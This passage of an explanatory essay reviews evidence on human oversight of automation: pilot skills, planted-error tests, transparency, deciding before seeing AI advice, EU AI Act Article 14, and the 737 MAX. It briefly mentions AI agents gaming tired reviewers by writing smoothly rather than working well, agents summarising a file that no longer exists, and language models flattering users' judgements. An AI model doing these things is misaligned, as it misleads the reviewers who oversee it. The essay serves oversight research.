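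Pilots described a similar situation in IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), a survey by the airlines' trade association. Only 36% of 5,241 pilots said their airline supported manual flying without limits. The share was 57% in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. Many other airlines allowed it within limits, but some pilots still avoided it because they feared punishment if the flight recordings showed a deviation.

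That fear about recordings persisted after the new guidance. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation-training press, reports it in a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. In the same survey, 30% of respondents admitted that they knew little about how well their own pilots flew by hand. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so they can't show whether the 2022 circular changed anything.

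The main drawback of manual practice may therefore be the risk of blame rather than the time it takes. A pilot who flies by hand will make small errors that the autopilot wouldn't have made. A claims handler who settles routine claims for practice will probably be slower than the software and may make more mistakes. If managers count those mistakes against handlers, they will avoid practising.

What people practise also matters. According to the FAA circular, accident reports link manual-flying errors in abnormal events to weak cognitive skills. Pilots in the skill tests had also declined most in cognitive skills, namely navigation and diagnosis. Turning off the autopilot but leaving the computer's map on gives little practice in either. The case for manual practice still rests on the finding that pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely, not on a trial that gave some pilots more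 practice than others.

### Training for surprises

Simulators let people practise emergencies safely, but the training can become predictable. In a 2013 study described in the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Stephen Casner and two airline pilots tested 18 pilots on three abnormal events that airlines must cover in regular training. Each pilot met the events both in the familiar training form and in a less predictable one. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when they knew what was coming, but less appropriately and with wide variation when they didn't.

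Casner's team thought that predictable training gives pilots practice in responding to an event but not in recognising it. An annual fraud exercise would have the same flaw if the handlers knew that every file was fraudulent. The team recommended switching off the automation during training so that pilots learn to identify a problem without its alerts.

A later experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested whether varied, unpredictable training helps pilots handle surprises. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that researchers divided 21 airline pilots into two groups and gave each pilot half an hour of simulated flying, with predictable scenarios for one group and varied, unpredictable ones for the other. In a surprise test afterwards, the group with unpredictable training used throttle and airspeed more effectively,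 according to PsyPost (2018). The groups did about equally well on the control tests, so the benefit seems to be specific to surprises.

Unpredictable training needn't take longer, since both groups in the experiment flew for the same amount of time. But someone has to keep inventing scenarios, because a scenario no longer surprises trainees who have heard about it from colleagues. The experiment was also small and can't show how long the benefit lasts.

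### Planted errors

In airport security, by contrast, X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, and screeners soon learn whether they caught the fake. This gives screeners practice, makes threats seem less rare, and lets their employer count the fakes they miss.

The method addresses people's well-documented tendency to miss rare targets. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again. The practice seems to work largely by making people more willing to report a target, so it can also produce more false alarms.

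Mitchell and colleagues propose the same test for people who review AI agents. An employer would plant errors in an agent's output, and reviewers who missed them would get a break, different work or more training. The employer could also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a file that was deleted for the test. The agent passes if it reports that the file is missing.

Suppose an insurer tests a claims handler by planting 40 faulty claims in a month, and the handler catches 30. The handler's true detection rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%, so one poor month is weak evidence of decline. A good score is evidence only that the handler catches errors like the planted ones. The insurer also has to make sure it never pays a planted claim.

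### Handing the task back

Another remedy is to have a person do an automated task for a while, more to restore attention than to preserve skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in 1996 with a flight simulator task like the one in the earlier complacency experiment. Participants were poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes, and when the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than before.

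That is a large benefit from a ten-minute manual period, at least within one session. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled studies of systems that move tasks between people and machines, and found that they reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. But these systems reallocate tasks for many reasons, often to relieve an overloaded person, so this result is weak evidence about whether a manual period keeps people alert.

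Each time work is returned to people for practice, there is a hand-over during which it can be unclear who is in charge. A claims office could easily arrange this practice by giving each handler an hour of ordinary claims a day, but a company running driverless taxis can't hand a moving car to a remote worker to keep their skills up.

### Showing what the machine is doing

People might also take over more successfully if the automation were what researchers call transparent, meaning that people could see what it was doing and why. In the best-known argument for transparency, Wickens says people lose track of an automated process partly because they remember their own actions better than a machine's. Designers can fix that only by automating less. But people also lose track because they can't see the machine's data and reasoning, and a better display could fix that without giving up any automation,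 a possibility Wickens calls a "free lunch".

His main evidence is an experiment with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. Software recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. Its advice was perfect for several rounds, but then it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft into conflict with a third one. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. This display helped slightly when the advice was right and a lot when the advice first failed.

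However, a side view of the traffic would also help a controller who had no automation, so the experiment is good evidence for showing people the raw facts they need but weaker evidence for explaining a machine's reasoning. It also didn't test how people cope when a less automated aid fails, and Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment has not been done yet.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what small automatic devices, such as controllers and safety interlocks, were doing. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit disappeared. An AI agent that settles a claim from start to finish is more like the automation in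 the third experiment.

Broader evidence on transparency is also disappointing. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of the leading theory of transparency, from US military research. Performance improved in some tests and not in others. Three of the studies didn't report results for situation awareness, one found small benefits and one found none. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies didn't show that transparency improves performance on average.

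One reason may be that people differ in how well they can use the extra information. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency made people more accurate in using automation only if they scored high on a measure of attention. A handler with a hundred files to get through may be too tired to read an explanation of each. On this evidence, a simple list of the documents the software failed to open seems likely to help more than a page about its reasoning.

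### Deciding before seeing the answer

People tend to stay close to a machine's answer once they have seen it. An employer can prevent this by making them record their own decision first.

In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose how to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its answer, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs led people to accept bad advice less often than when they were shown the answer with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may remove the safeguard.

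Results were less favourable in a 2022 study of professionals, in which Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Recording the opinion didn't take them longer overall.

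Deciding before seeing the machine's advice therefore seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The added independence helps if the person is more accurate than the machine, but it will probably do harm if the machine is more accurate, unless somebody investigates the disagreements.

An insurer could combine random checks with manual practice. Suppose its software settles 10,000 claims a day and sends a random 200 of them to handlers, who don't see the software's answer. At ten minutes per claim, the sample takes about 33 hours, a day's work for a little over four people. The handlers keep seeing ordinary claims, and every disagreement with the software points to a possible mistake by either. Unlike a review of escalated claims, the sample includes claims the software was sure about.

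### Proposals for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a long list of measures, including planted errors and early decisions. Their paper tests none of them, so the evidence comes from other sources.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | Decide first, or answer a question such as what would change your mind | Deciding first reduced over-reliance, but also made people reject good advice |
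| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do alone, or review related actions together | Mostly reasoning about how to save attention |
| Watching the reviewer | Planted errors, or records of review time and disagreement | Frequent targets helped in visual search |
| Training | Regular work without AI | Recent practice went with greater precision in pilots |
| Scheduling | Breaks, or rotation between assisted and unassisted work | Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring in a simulator |
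| Role design | Reviewers who don't benefit from approval, and no targets for output | Mostly reasoning about incentives |

None of the experiments in the last column involved someone supervising an AI agent through a long task. Combining several measures is still reasonable, because breaks, planted errors and separate reviewers don't depend on people noticing that they are tired.

Two of the proposals are new. One would track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other would check whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires, for example by becoming more confident and easier to skim. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a feedback loop when developers train agents on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents more for writing smoothly than for doing the work well.

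Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. A measure also tends to become less useful once people know they are judged by it. If a manager rewards long review times, reviewers can leave a file open without reading it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. High-risk uses listed in the Act include hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The list does not include pet insurance claims, and separate rules cover cars and aircraft.

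Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards should suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
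- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

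Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Because it doesn't apply yet, nobody can say how courts will interpret it.

The reference to automation bias is unusual because the law names a psychological weakness in the people it relies on. But being aware of a bias doesn't mean people can resist it, and the review of complacency research found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure how many they catch using planted cases. A company could give its staff a clear manual, a warning about bias and a stop button without knowing whether they would notice a wrong decision.

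### Whether people can do what the law asks

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by an algorithm alone, while others required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm or that their involvement be meaningful. Green concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In the research he reviewed, people followed bad advice, overruled good advice, and were poor at telling the two apart. Explanations of the advice didn't reliably help them.

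Green's second objection is that such policies can make things worse. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a human check makes it look safe, then blame the official who failed to catch the fault. The official then serves as a moral crumple zone in a role that the law requires.

His alternative puts the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency couldn't go ahead without approval. Under the same rule, an insurer would have to test its handlers on planted errors before the software went live. The process would be slow, and public review can become a formality, but it would require evidence that oversight works, which Article 14 does not.

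Green's conclusion is too sweeping if read as a claim about all human oversight, because the Swedish breast-screening trial is a counterexample. The trial's screening arrangement would still pass Green's test, though, because researchers evaluated it in a randomised trial.

Some defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists others, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity and slowing a process down. Someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want to explain their case to a person, even one who makes mistakes as often as the software. This is a good reason to offer an appeal, though it doesn't justify telling the public that human review makes the software safe.

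Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable but thinks researchers and regulators focus too much on one person and one machine. On this view, overseers are only as good as their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Banks worries that professionals who consult an AI will consult each other less. A study Banks cites found that leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

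Accidents give this idea mixed support. A newly arrived supervisor may have helped at Three Mile Island, but the supervisors called in during the Michigan pipeline spill did not. Banks offers no trial of the idea, but does draw attention to the role of colleagues, which other designs overlook. Having to decide first made the veterinary radiologists less interested in a colleague's opinion. A study that measured only their agreement with the AI would have missed this effect.

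### Removing the human role

Sometimes the evidence will show that no available person can do the job, however good the display or the training. The organisation can then decline to automate, or it can automate without relying on a human takeover. Bainbridge recommended the second option for processes that can fail within seconds.

People aren't always the safer backup, as Three Mile Island showed. Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody has shown AI systems to be reliable enough to make oversight unnecessary in general. But a company only needs to show that its system is reliable enough for one task, in the conditions where a person would otherwise have stepped in.

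An average error rate isn't enough for this, because those conditions may be rare. The system also needs a safe state it can reach without help, such as a car stopped at the roadside. Somebody outside the system also has to be able to detect its failures and withdraw it.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company only partly meets these conditions. Its MCAS software could push the nose down automatically, and Boeing meant it to work without the pilots noticing. Skraaning and colleagues reproduce emails between the software's developers and the regulator as evidence that this was deliberate. They accept that automation can run invisibly if it is fail-safe, but MCAS wasn't, since it acted on a single sensor. In 2018 and 2019, it pushed the nose down repeatedly after false readings on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had relied on the pilots to step in if MCAS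 failed, but hadn't told them about the system.

For high-risk uses, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that someone be able to override or stop the system, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A company could therefore drop approvals that have become a formality and spend the time on audits and appeals.

The law may not require even that much for small pet insurance claims, but an insurer would still need both. Appeals to a person will catch some of the claims the software wrongly refuses, because those customers have a reason to complain. Nobody has that reason when the software wrongly pays a claim, so the insurer will find those mistakes only if someone checks for them.
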